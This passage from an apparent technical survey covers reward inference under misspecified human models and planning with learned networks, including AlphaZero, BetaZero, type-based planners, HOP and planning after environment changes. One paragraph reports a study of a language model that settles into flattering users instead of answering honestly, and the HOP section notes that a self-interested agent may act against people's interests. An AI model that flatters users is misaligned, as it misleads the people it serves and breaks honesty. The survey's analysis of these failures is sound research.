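Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the stand-in. In one layout, they used only the top pot and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they kept going round the kitchen in one direction and repeatedly collided with anyone coming the other way. Agents trained with the imitation network did much better because they had learned to use either pot and to give way.

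The researchers also tested planners on two of the layouts. A planner performed well when given an exact model of the stand-in, but got stuck in loops when given the imitation network instead. The trained agent had also used an imitation network but did better. One likely reason is that its practice partner acted partly at random, which exposed the agent to many situations, whereas the planner relied on one fixed prediction for each situation.

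In a study with 60 people, each of whom played with only one type of agent, the agents trained on human play scored significantly higher overall than those trained with themselves (p = 0.01) or with a population of AI agents (p < 0.01). They did better in three layouts and about as well in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the AI's habits and adapted to them. Even a rough model of people can help, but these scores don't show how much of the benefit came from the model's accuracy rather than the variety it added to training.

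Later work tried to vary the practice partners more deliberately. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an AI that had practised with many skilled partners, all of whom tried to maximise the game's score. When a human collected only tomatoes, the AI ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including practice partners with their own preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

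*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that followed different conventions. In one layout, it was the only agent tested that scored significantly better with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). In fewer than half of 5,000 situations from its games with people did the play clearly match a single convention. Practice in a wide range of situations may therefore have mattered more than finding the one convention that people use. (Laidlaw and colleagues later compared eight human models in Minecraft.)

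### How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions, the paper constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. Improving the model step by step may therefore not make assistants safer.

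The trick is to change the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, a person with certain preferences is a billion times likelier than the model expects to choose something within a tiny interval around the observed action. The interval is so small that the overall difference between person and model is negligible. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, and prove a more reassuring result for more ordinary ones:

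E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[D_KL]

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward parameter and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as θ varies. Both the true and the assumed model must have a single peak of this kind, a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, a better model lowers the upper bound on the expected error.

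The paper's bound on the divergence can be very loose. For a person who puts too little weight on later rewards, the bound depends on the person's discount factor and the one the assistant assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it is 100.

The errors were much smaller in experiments by Hong and colleagues. They simulated biased people in grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, and recorded ten real people playing the game. Many of the real players misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model got closer to their actual behaviour. But in all these tests the assistant had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and an assistant that has to learn a person's preferences about many things can go wrong in far more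 ways.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models would still give the right answer with unlimited data. They count two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Let f be the assumed human model and g the true one, each of which turns a reward function R into behaviour. Then f tolerates the difference only if

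g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that turns each reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model would expect from someone with equivalent preferences.

This condition is strict for the Boltzmann model. The only ranking-preserving transformation that affects Boltzmann behaviour is multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which has the same effect as changing β. With unlimited data, the model is therefore robust to a wrong β but to no other error. The condition is looser if the assistant only needs to find the best policy for the environment in which it observed the person. In that case, the person only has to take every action sometimes, with the best actions in each situation always being the most likely.

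Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow the inferred reward to be approximate. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank policies identically, to 1, when they are exact opposites. A model of the person is ε-robust if it can explain everything the person might do and the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

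Even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Some changes to a reward function have no effect on the behaviour of a person with one discount factor but would affect someone with another. If the assistant assumes the wrong factor, it cannot infer the size of such a change from the person's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also criticise measuring the difference between reward functions by the ordinary distance between their parameters. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing any decision, while two tiny but opposite reward functions are close together. The two groups' results are compatible, since Hong and colleagues study ordinary errors in simple problems and Skalse and Abate study the worst case over all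 reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment of the theory, also cites experiments in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

### Which errors more data cures

More observations will eventually correct a poor prior if the prior gives the truth some probability and the human model is right. They usually also correct the effects of a wrong β. In the kitchen example, suppose the person reaches for the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time but the assistant assumes 90 per cent. After one reach for stock, the assistant gives soup a probability of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.67. It is overconfident and may start cooking too soon, but with enough observations it will still settle on the right dish.

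People who are still learning what they like can cause a similar temporary error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models them as Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimate of their own reward, which improves over time. Under one version of the assumption, the limit on their average error falls tenfold when the number of steps rises a hundredfold, so their early mistakes matter less and less. (Preferences that themselves change are a different problem.)

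A systematic habit can have the opposite effect. Suppose a person making soup has to move the flour jar to get at the stock, and so reaches for flour six times in ten. The assistant still assumes that people reach for the right ingredient nine times in ten. After six reaches for flour and four for stock, it assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the person making bread. If it knew about the jar, it would assign 6 per cent after the same ten observations. More observations in the same proportions would make the assistant more confident that the person is making bread.

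*Human irrationality* found that treating every biased person as Boltzmann-rational harmed the assistant's inferences much more than any of the biases did when the assistant knew about them. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes for a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The assistant wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

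The assistant can make a similar mistake about which options the person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who couldn't evaluate the cheaper of two packages picks the flashy one, and a robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the best response available to the person for the worst possible one, and updates towards the opposite of what they want.

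The Boltzmann model can also mispredict people's choices when some options are similar. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the model partly from the axiom that the relative probability of two actions doesn't depend on what else is available, and warns against using it where related actions violate this axiom. Adding a second, identical bag of flour to the counter lowers the model's probability that a cook making soup reaches for stock from 0.90 to 0.82, although the cook has no reason to behave differently.

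An assistant's own actions can also keep it from seeing the evidence it needs. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies a language model that chooses between honest and sycophantic answers and learns from the response. Its belief settles on the hypothesis closest to the data its own behaviour produces. Suppose users like honest answers 90 per cent of the time and flattering ones 60 per cent, but the model assumes that the two figures add up to 100. If it starts by flattering people, it sees 60 per cent approval, estimates that honesty would get 40, and keeps flattering them, which produces more data that seems to confirm its choice.

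### Widening the model

The example of the soup cook with the awkward flour jar also shows the limits of the main remedies. If the assistant inferred the person's reliability instead of assuming it, it might estimate 60 per cent. After the same ten reaches, it would give bread a probability of 77 per cent instead of 99. It would then be less likely to act too soon, but its belief would still move towards bread with each batch of observations.

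Checking how well the model fits the cook's choices would give an earlier warning. A bread cook who is right 90 per cent of the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching for flour six times or fewer in ten, and the assistant's model of a soup cook fits even worse. The assistant could then stop relying on its inference and ask the cook.

A broader prior can correct the belief itself, because more data helps when one of the hypotheses is right. Suppose the assistant had initially given a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the person is making soup and reaches for flour six times in ten. After the first ten reaches, it would give soup a probability of 28 per cent, and after another ten with the same proportions, 89 per cent.

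But if the assistant also considers a careless bread cook who reaches for flour six times in ten, it can't tell the two apart, however long it watches. Both explain the reaches equally well, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Skalse and Abate cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that an assistant can't learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one data set by preferring the simplest combined explanation. The assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as an answer to a question or the sight of the finished dish.

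## Search guided by learned policies and values (2017 to 2024)

An assistant with a good model of a person still has to work out what to do. The tree-search planners described earlier started almost from scratch at every move, and estimated the value of unfamiliar situations by simulating further play with random moves or hand-written rules. By 2016, the Go program AlphaGo was using neural networks to make better guesses. Later programs extended the idea to other board games, where nothing is hidden, and then to problems where the planner has to search over beliefs.

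### How AlphaZero joins search and learning

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position s and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability P(s, a) for each move a, and the value head gives the expected outcome v of the game, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

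Both heads reduce the computation needed for search. The policy head narrows the tree, because the planner spends most of its simulations on moves to which that head assigns a high probability. The value head shortens each simulation, because the planner records v when it reaches a position that is new to the tree instead of playing to the end of the game.

The search also produces the network's training data. After each search, the planner works out π(a), the share of the simulations that began with move a. When the game ends, it also has the outcome z. Training then reduces the quantity

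(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s, a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the value towards the real outcome, and the second pulls the policy towards the result of the search. Suppose the policy head gives a move a probability of 0.3, but the search looks ahead and spends 60 per cent of its simulations on it. Training moves the 0.3 towards 0.6, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further.

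AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training AlphaZero took a lot of computation, however, with 5,000 specialised processors used just to generate the games it learned from.

### One selection step

AlphaZero's planner chooses its way through the tree with a rule called PUCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

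Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

As in the older UCT rule, Q is the average result so far, N is the number of visits, and c scales the bonus for rarely tried actions. But here the bonus is also proportional to the network's probability P.

In the earlier UCT example, the planner had run 100 simulations, 90 with an action that averaged 6 and 10 with an action that averaged 5. With c = 5, UCT went back to the neglected action. Suppose that the policy head gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their PUCT scores are then

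6 + 5 × 0.9 × 10 / 91 = 6.49

5 + 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 5.45

and the planner stays with the first. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7, the scores would be 6.16 and 8.18, and it would try the second.

A poor guess from the policy head can delay the planner without misleading it permanently. With a probability of 0.1 and unchanged averages, the planner next tries the neglected action after about 670 simulations in total. But if the probability is zero, the bonus stays zero however long the search runs. Errors in the value head do more direct damage because they enter the averages. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) deals with networks whose guesses no longer suit the environment.

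### Why hidden goals cause trouble

AlphaZero's network needs the full state as input, which an assistant can't provide if the state includes the person's goal. The assistant could enter the most likely goal instead. In the kitchen example, however, the network would then receive the same input whether the probability of bread is 0.6 or 0.95, even though the assistant should wait in the first case and start the bread in the second. In *BetaZero*, Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of an earlier planner for automated driving that used the most likely state.

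A planner can also draw several possible states, search each one as if it were visible, and combine the results. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a version of AlphaZero for games with hidden information that does this by averaging the policies from the separate searches. In the kitchen, each search would immediately start the dish wanted in its sampled state, so the average policy would start the bread 60 per cent of the time and the soup 40 per cent, and would never wait. Averaging the values instead would repeat QMDP's error of scoring waiting at 9 when it is worth 7.

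The tree and the network therefore both need to work with beliefs. A belief can take infinitely many values, and the next belief depends on what the planner observes, so simulations rarely reach exactly the same belief twice. Updating a belief inside the tree is also slow, so the planner can run fewer simulations, and the visit counts that AlphaZero uses as training targets become less reliable.

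### Planning on beliefs with BetaZero

BetaZero, which Moss and colleagues revised in 2024, adapts AlphaZero to POMDPs. Each main node of its tree is a belief, whereas a node in POMCP is a history of actions and observations. To evaluate an action, the planner draws a state from the belief, simulates the result and an observation, and updates the whole belief with a particle filter. The value head estimates the value of each new belief.

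A network can't easily take a belief made of 500 or 1,000 particles as its input, so BetaZero summarises the particles by their mean and standard deviation. One of its test problems, LightDark, shows why the standard deviation matters. An agent on a line gains 100 points for stopping within one unit of the origin and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else. It can measure its position accurately only near a light, which is ten units away in the harder version. If the agent estimates that it is at 0, it should stop if the standard deviation is 0.2 but go to the light first if it is 5. Moss and colleagues tried giving the network only the mean in this problem and found that information about uncertainty was crucial for learning.

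The summary still omits correlations between items. Suppose an assistant believes that a person wants either bread with butter or soup with cream, at even odds. The mean and standard deviation for each of the four items are 0.5. They would be the same if butter and cream were equally likely with either dish. Seeing the person take out butter would reveal the dish only in the first case, but the network receives the same summary in both, so it can't estimate how useful the observation would be. The tree keeps the full belief, so the search can partly compensate.

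BetaZero uses progressive widening to stop the tree from spreading too thinly. It adds a new next belief for an action only while the number already in the tree is below kN^α, where N is the number of times the planner has tried that action. Otherwise, the simulation continues from one of the existing next beliefs. In LightDark the limit was 2N^0.1, or about three next beliefs after 100 tries and four after 1,000.

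BetaZero can limit the number of actions in the same way, drawing each new one from the policy head so that promising actions enter the tree first. When Moss and colleagues drew new actions uniformly at random, training failed, even in LightDark, which has only three actions.

The last change concerns the training target. With few simulations, an action may have a high visit count only because the planner was still exploring. BetaZero therefore weights the counts by value:

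π(b, a) ∝ N(b, a) × exp(Q(b, a))

Suppose one action has six visits and an average value of 1, and another has four visits and an average value of 2. AlphaZero's target would be 0.6 and 0.4, while BetaZero's would be 0.36 and 0.64. BetaZero's target depends on the scale of the rewards, as in the Boltzmann model, so averages of 10 and 20 would give the second action almost all the weight. The designer can reduce the influence of the values or the counts with two further settings.

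### What BetaZero scored

The largest test was RockSample(20,20). A robot crosses a grid of 400 squares containing 20 rocks, each of which may be good or bad. It knows where the rocks are, and its sensor is less reliable for rocks that are further away. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid earns 10. There are about 419 million states. The average scores over 100 runs, with later rewards counting for less, were:

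| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| BetaZero | 13.09 |
| AdaOPS, with simple bounds on the values | 11.66 |
| BetaZero, without initial estimates for new actions | 11.00 |
| POMCPOW, with hand-designed heuristics | 10.22 |
| POMCPOW, without heuristics | 4.03 |
| BetaZero's value head, looking one step ahead | 3.57 |
| BetaZero's policy head alone | 2.03 |

POMCPOW is a relative of POMCP that can also handle continuous observations, and AdaOPS is another planner that searches without a trained network. Neither of BetaZero's heads did well alone, but a search guided by both got the best score with only 100 simulations per move. POMCPOW's scores levelled off below BetaZero's, even when it ran up to 10 million simulations. BetaZero's lead over AdaOPS depended on using the value head to give each action an initial estimate when adding it to the tree. When these estimates started from zero instead,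 BetaZero scored slightly below AdaOPS.

In the harder version of LightDark, the policy head alone scored 13.74, the full method 16.77 and POMCPOW 0.68. Here the network had learned most of the solution, and search added about 3 points.

Good heuristics could still match the trained network on some problems. On a smaller RockSample grid, AdaOPS scored 20.67 and BetaZero 20.15, well within the margin of error. AdaOPS used the QMDP solution as an upper bound on the values there, but computing that solution for every combination of rocks was impractical on the larger grid. In a mineral exploration task, where the planner decides where to drill before opening or abandoning a mine, BetaZero scored 10.67 and POMCPOW 9.43, with standard errors of more than 2.

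BetaZero also needs training before it can act. On one high-end graphics processor and 50 parallel processes, training took nearly two hours for RockSample(20,20) and more than six hours for mineral exploration. Moss and colleagues say the training may not be worthwhile when good heuristics are available. The method also assumes that the designer has an accurate model of the problem, which for an assistant would include a model of the person.

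### Other ways to represent a belief

Moss and colleagues suggested that a network could read the particles directly, through a layer whose output doesn't depend on their order. This would avoid the problem with the butter and cream, because each particle would record a complete combination. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) cites BetaZero and the Set Transformer, a network design that can ignore the order of its inputs in this way.

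*SkyNet* (2026) avoids explicit beliefs, on the grounds that methods like BetaZero are effective but add a lot of computation. It builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and carries an internal summary from one step to the next. SkyNet also trains this summary to predict outcomes, so that it retains useful information about what is hidden. It leaves the search unchanged.

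If an assistant relied on such a summary, its designers could not easily read off the probability of each goal or check it against Bayes' rule. This would make the checks on the human model described in the previous section harder to apply.

### When the hidden state is another agent's type

Unlike rocks and ore, which stay the same whatever the planner does, another agent acts on its own observations, so the planner has to predict its behaviour as well as infer what it is like. One approach assumes that the agent is one of several known types. Each type is a complete policy that gives the probability of each action after any history.

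*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* extends POMCP in this way. Each particle in the planner's belief is one hypothesis about the state of the world, the other agent's type, and what that agent has seen and done. In each simulation, the planner draws one particle and simulates the other agent acting according to that particle's type and history.

PUCT guides the search, but the planner doesn't train a new network to supply the probabilities. It has a small set of ready-made policies, typically four or five, and plays them with each other for 1,000 simulated episodes per pairing to build a table of average rewards. For each type m of the other agent, it then gives its own policy k a weight of

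σ(k | m) ∝ exp(U(k, m) / τ)

where U is the average reward from the table and τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best policy. In the main experiments, τ was 0.25. If two policies average 0.9 and 0.4 with a certain partner, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

This weighting scheme is the meta-policy. At each node of the tree, the planner averages over its belief about the partner's type as well:

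P(a | h) = Σ b(m | h) Σ σ(k | m) π_k(a | h)

Here h is the planner's history, the first sum runs over types, and the second runs over the planner's own policies. AlphaZero sets P once, when a position enters the tree. This planner revises P as more simulations pass through a node, because a new node contains only one particle and its belief is very rough at first. If the designer adds a new type, the planner needs to fill in only the new entries in the table.

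In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, an earlier version of the work, Schwartz and Kurniawati point out that choosing a policy separately for each type assumes the planner will know the partner's type after a single step. QMDP makes a similar assumption, and like QMDP, the guidance may neglect actions that gather information. For instance, if none of the ready-made policies ever asks a question, the meta-policy gives asking a probability of zero.

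The planner can recover from this because it mixes the guidance equally with a uniform distribution. With five actions, each has a probability of at least 0.1. All the simulations also share one tree of histories, as in POMCP, so the search correctly values an action that gathers information once it has tried that action often enough. The planner's estimates converge on the best achievable value, provided the other agent is one of the known types and the prior over types is right.

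### How well the meta-policy worked

The tests covered driving, a chase between an evader and a pursuer, and cooperative hunting, with up to about 10¹⁴ states. In every environment, the new planner earned more reward than an adapted version of the best earlier method given the same planning time. In two of them, it matched a player that was given its partner's type and used the best ready-made policy for that type. With 20 seconds per move, the new planner searched about 13 moves ahead, while the earlier method searched about five.

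The researchers also gave the earlier method the meta-policy's value estimates without its action probabilities, and it performed worse than when it used random play. The estimates for different actions were often so close that noise in the simulations hid the differences. PUCT avoids this by favouring the actions that the ready-made policies make more likely, although the search would then take longer to overcome bad policies.

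Schwartz and Kurniawati had tested the components separately. In cooperative hunting, tracking the partner's type improved performance a lot even without search. In the other environments, tracking the type without search was no better than choosing a policy from the table at the start, and sometimes worse. On average, the planner never became certain of its partner's type. In a food-gathering game it could not identify the type at all, but it still predicted the partner's actions fairly well, probably because the types behaved similarly. An assistant may likewise not need to know which of two goals a person has if both call for the same help.

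The later paper also tested the planner with partners from outside the known set. The planner still did better than the earlier method, but it earned significantly lower rewards than it did with known partners.

### Inferring goals across episodes

Describing a partner by a list of complete policies is restrictive. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists only the possible goals and uses a neural network trained to predict how a player with each goal will act. Its planner, HOP, uses these predictions as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, much as an assistant uses its model of a human.

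HOP updates its belief on two timescales. Within an episode, it applies Bayes' rule after every action. Between episodes, it adjusts the prior towards the goal that the other player last pursued:

new prior = α × old prior + (1 − α) × last goal

The last term is 1 for the goal that the player pursued and 0 for the others. With α = 0.95, the value used when HOP was paired with new partners, a prior of 0.8 on hunting stags falls to 0.29 after 20 episodes in which the partner hunts hares.

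For each move, HOP samples a goal for every other player from its belief and runs a tree search with those goals fixed. It repeats this five or eight times, averages the resulting action values, and usually picks an action with a high average. A policy and value network guides each search with PUCT and learns from the results, as in AlphaZero.

HOP holds the goals fixed within each search, so, like QMDP, it would place no value on the information gained by asking a question. It would suit partners who reveal their goals by acting, but it has no good way to decide when to give up reward for information. Drawing so few goals also adds noise. A goal with a probability of 5 per cent is missing from all eight draws about two times in three. Unlike a particle filter, HOP stores the probabilities, so it doesn't lose that goal permanently.

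Huang and colleagues tested HOP in two games for four players. In the stag hunt, two or more players can catch a stag together and share 10 points, or a player can catch a hare alone for 1 point. In the snowdrift game, everyone gets 6 points when someone clears a drift, but those who clear it lose 4 points between them. HOP first learned by playing with copies of itself and then had 2,400 steps to adapt to three unfamiliar players.

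The scores below are from a stag hunt with two stags, played with each of three kinds of partner. A score of 1 matches an agent that had trained at length with the same partners, and 0 matches random play.

| Version of HOP | Self-interested learners | Random players | Players who always hunt hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| No update between episodes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
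| No update within episodes | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Predicts actions without inferring goals | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Updating between episodes helped most with partners whose habits were stable, and updating within episodes helped with partners who kept changing. HOP scored low with the hare hunters because its practice partners had mostly hunted stags, which gave it a strong but mistaken prior.

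HOP scored best or tied for best with all six kinds of partner in this game and with five of the six in the snowdrift game. With the sixth, a group that always cleared snow, HOP scored 0.48 and the version that didn't infer goals scored 0.67. So inferring goals doesn't always help, even when the designer has supplied the right list of goals.

HOP's partners were all programs, and it maximises its own reward rather than a shared one. Huang and colleagues warn that its actions may therefore conflict with people's interests, and suggest that it could infer and pursue human preferences. The designer also has to define the goals by hand, which is easy with stags and hares but hard when a person could want any of a vast number of things. AssistanceZero, the planner that Laidlaw and colleagues built for Minecraft, combines learned guidance with a belief over a vast number of possible goals.

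## Planning with a network trained on a different environment (2022 to 2026)

HOP's practice games prepared it poorly for hare hunters, and a network's training can likewise prepare a planner poorly for changed surroundings. Suppose someone rearranges their kitchen after an assistant's network has been trained. The assistant may correctly infer that they want soup, and may even have an up-to-date map of the kitchen, but the network still directs its search towards the cupboard where the stock used to be. How soon the assistant finds the stock depends on how quickly the search can correct for the network's outdated suggestion.

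### How old guesses delay a search

Suppose a planner can take an old route, which is now blocked, or a new one, which leads to the goal. The policy head learned its probabilities before the blockage and gives the old route 0.95 and the new route 0.05. The old route has an average value of 0.7, and the new one starts at 0. With a constant of 1, the PUCT scores after N simulations, all of them along the old route, are

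old route: 0.7 + 0.95 √N / (1 + N)

new route: 0.05 √N

After 100 simulations, the old route scores 0.79 and the new one scores 0.5, so the planner continues with the old route. It first tries the new one after about 230 simulations. If the policy head had given each route a probability of 0.5, the planner would have first tried the new route after 4 simulations.

Trying the new route once may not be enough. If the value head also wrongly rates it at 0, the planner doesn't try it again until it has run about 860 simulations.

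This example assumes that the old route's average stays at 0.7, whereas in a real search it would fall as simulations ran into the blockage. It also assumes that the new route is valued at 0 until the planner tries it, though some planners start with an estimate from the value head or try every action once before comparing scores. Dropping either assumption could shorten the delay. But BetaZero used only 100 simulations per move in its largest test, and with that budget the planner in the example would never try the new route.

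### Tic-tac-toe with a blocked square

In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) trained AlphaZero on a board of 49 squares, one of which is blocked by a brick. A player wins by getting four in a row. If the board fills up before anyone does, the player who went second wins. The player who goes first can force a win wherever the brick is.

AlphaZero trained for two weeks with the brick in the centre. It then played first against a conventional program that searches two moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. AlphaZero won all 100 games on the board it had trained on. When the researchers moved the brick one square diagonally, it lost all 100, and raising the simulations per move from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. The network's input included the brick's position, and the search used the correct rules. Plain tree search, with 10,000 simulations and no network,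 won 51 of 100 games on each board.

These all-or-nothing scores suggest that the games varied little, so a second test is more informative. In this test, AlphaZero played ten games with the brick in each of the 49 possible positions. Tan and Motani also trained versions on boards where the brick's position varied at random between two or three squares. The shares of games won were:

| Brick positions in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
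|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 74% |
| Two | 62% | 85% |
| Three | 90% | 99% |

Training on two extra positions helped more than doing ten times as much search, and the extra search raised the time per move from 6 seconds to 55. Varied training improves the network's guesses before the planner uses them, but the designer has to anticipate what kind of change will occur.

### Weighing old values against a fresh search

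Sometimes nobody anticipated the change and there is no time to retrain. If traffic in a city suddenly gets worse, dispatchers still have to send ambulances while a new network is in training. Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey (2022), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proposed mixing the old network's action values into the search. Their planner replaces the average in the UCT rule with

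α Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) G(s, a)

where G is the average from the current search and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old values count.

The researchers tested the method on cart-pole, in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. When gravity rose from 9.8 to 30 m/s², the mixture with α = 0.75 achieved the maximum score with only 50 simulations per move. When the cart's mass rose from 1 to 25 kg, no mixture clearly improved on plain search. The researchers also changed the reward to give more when the cart was near the centre of its track. The mixture scored higher than the old policy and needed fewer simulations than plain search. Of the tests, this one is most like a change in what a person wants, although the planner did not have to infer the new reward.

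*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method. The planner runs an ordinary search without the network and applies the same mixture only when it chooses its real action. Suppose the old values are 0.9 for going left and 0.6 for going right, and the search now estimates 0.3 and 0.7. If the weight on the old values is α = 0.5, the mixed values are 0.6 and 0.65, so the planner goes right. With α = 0.75 they are 0.75 and 0.625, so it goes left.

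Pettet and colleagues prove that the planner chooses the best action if

αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ / 2

Here ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search's estimates, and ψ is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. This guarantee gives no reason to mix the two sources. If it holds for a mixture, it also holds for the more accurate source alone, because a weighted average of two errors is never smaller than the smaller one. Mixing can still help in practice because the errors are of different kinds: the old values are steady but out of date, while estimates from a short search with a correct model are noisy.

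The paper also bounds ε by γηR / (1 − γ)², where η is the largest total change in the outcome probabilities of any action and R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 990, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

They tested it in four environments, with every planner using the current model for its search and AlphaZero keeping its old network. In cart-pole the score is the number of steps for which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 2,500. Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking are small grids with slippery ground and places to fall, and in Lunar Lander the change is a wind. A selection of the average scores shows how much the results varied:

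| Test | Old values alone | Fresh search alone | AlphaZero | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity 50 m/s² | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart-pole, gravity 500 m/s² | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Cart-pole, pole of 1.2 kg instead of 0.1 | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen Lake, one move in three goes as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff Walking, slipperiness 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
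| Lunar Lander, wind 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

The mixture did better than both of its sources in cart-pole and Frozen Lake. In Cliff Walking it scored the same as fresh search at every level of slipperiness above zero, which suggests that it fell back to α = 0 and ignored the misleading old values. In Lunar Lander it matched the old values, as it would with α = 1. In cart-pole, AlphaZero did better than the mixture with the 1.2 kg and 1.3 kg poles. AlphaZero's low scores in Lunar Lander are weak evidence of how it handles change, because it scored −286 there even without wind.

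These results depend on choosing α well. Pettet and colleagues chose it by trying several settings in the updated simulator, with only a few search simulations per move. This took 80 seconds in cart-pole, compared with 430 seconds to retrain the network that supplied the old values and nearly nine hours to retrain AlphaZero.

### Mazes with moved openings

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) keeps the old network inside the search and changes how the planner allocates its simulations. The tests use mazes of 8 by 8 squares, where an agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right through an opening in each of two horizontal walls. Reaching the goal after t steps scores 0.95ᵗ. Bumping into a wall uses up a step but has no other penalty.

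The researchers trained one set of networks with the first opening on the left and the second on the right, and another set with the sides reversed. They then moved one or both openings. The planner received a correct map of the new maze but kept its old network. Their method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes to AlphaZero's search:

1. Greedy search: the planner sets the PUCT constant to 0, so it always follows the action with the highest average value so far.
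2. Tree reuse: after each real step, it keeps the part of the search tree that starts from the agent's new position. If several branches do, it keeps the deepest.
3. Loop removal: if a simulated path returns to a square it has already visited, the planner deletes the move that led back there.

Less exploration can help a planner in a changed maze, because the old value head overrates the squares near a closed opening and a bump lowers the estimate only through discounting. If the network's estimate for a square there is 0.7, a path with one bump is worth 0.67, and it takes 14 bumps in a row to bring the value down to 0.34. A planner that spreads its simulations over many actions builds mostly short paths, which end before the estimates have fallen much. A greedy planner builds a few long ones, so it can detect sooner that the old route is blocked and look for a way around. The ordinary AlphaZero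 planners in the study also did best with an exploration constant of 0 or 0.1.

In the hardest tests, both openings switched sides, so an agent trained to go down through the left opening and then across to the right one had to do the reverse. Ordinary AlphaZero hardly improved on these mazes even with a fairly large number of simulations. Replacing PUCT with UCT, which ignores the policy head, helped in some of the easier mazes, but the search still relied on the old value head and scored far below Extra-Deep Planning. Extra-Deep Planning found near-optimal routes in every test maze, even with few simulations. These results are averages over ten trained networks with ten runs each.

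The researchers then tested the planner on the two reversed mazes with one change removed at a time. Restoring exploration, with a constant of 1, lowered the score when there were few simulations. Building a new tree at every step lowered it more. Both losses shrank with more simulations. But without loop removal, the score was close to zero however many simulations the planner ran.

Greedy search fails without loop removal because it has no exploration bonus to draw it away from the closed opening. The agent can bump into the wall, step aside and return to bump into it again, and each extra move reduces the estimated value by only 5 per cent. The network also overrates the nearby squares, so the planner can keep extending such paths for a long time.

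The researchers built a 512-node tree from a square between the two walls to see whether more search would eventually solve this. Without loop removal, the planner kept exploring towards the right-hand corner and never searched past the wall. With loop removal, every move in a simulated path has to reach a new square, so the path can't stay near the closed opening for long. The planner then reached the goal many times in its simulations, most of which explored the route there.

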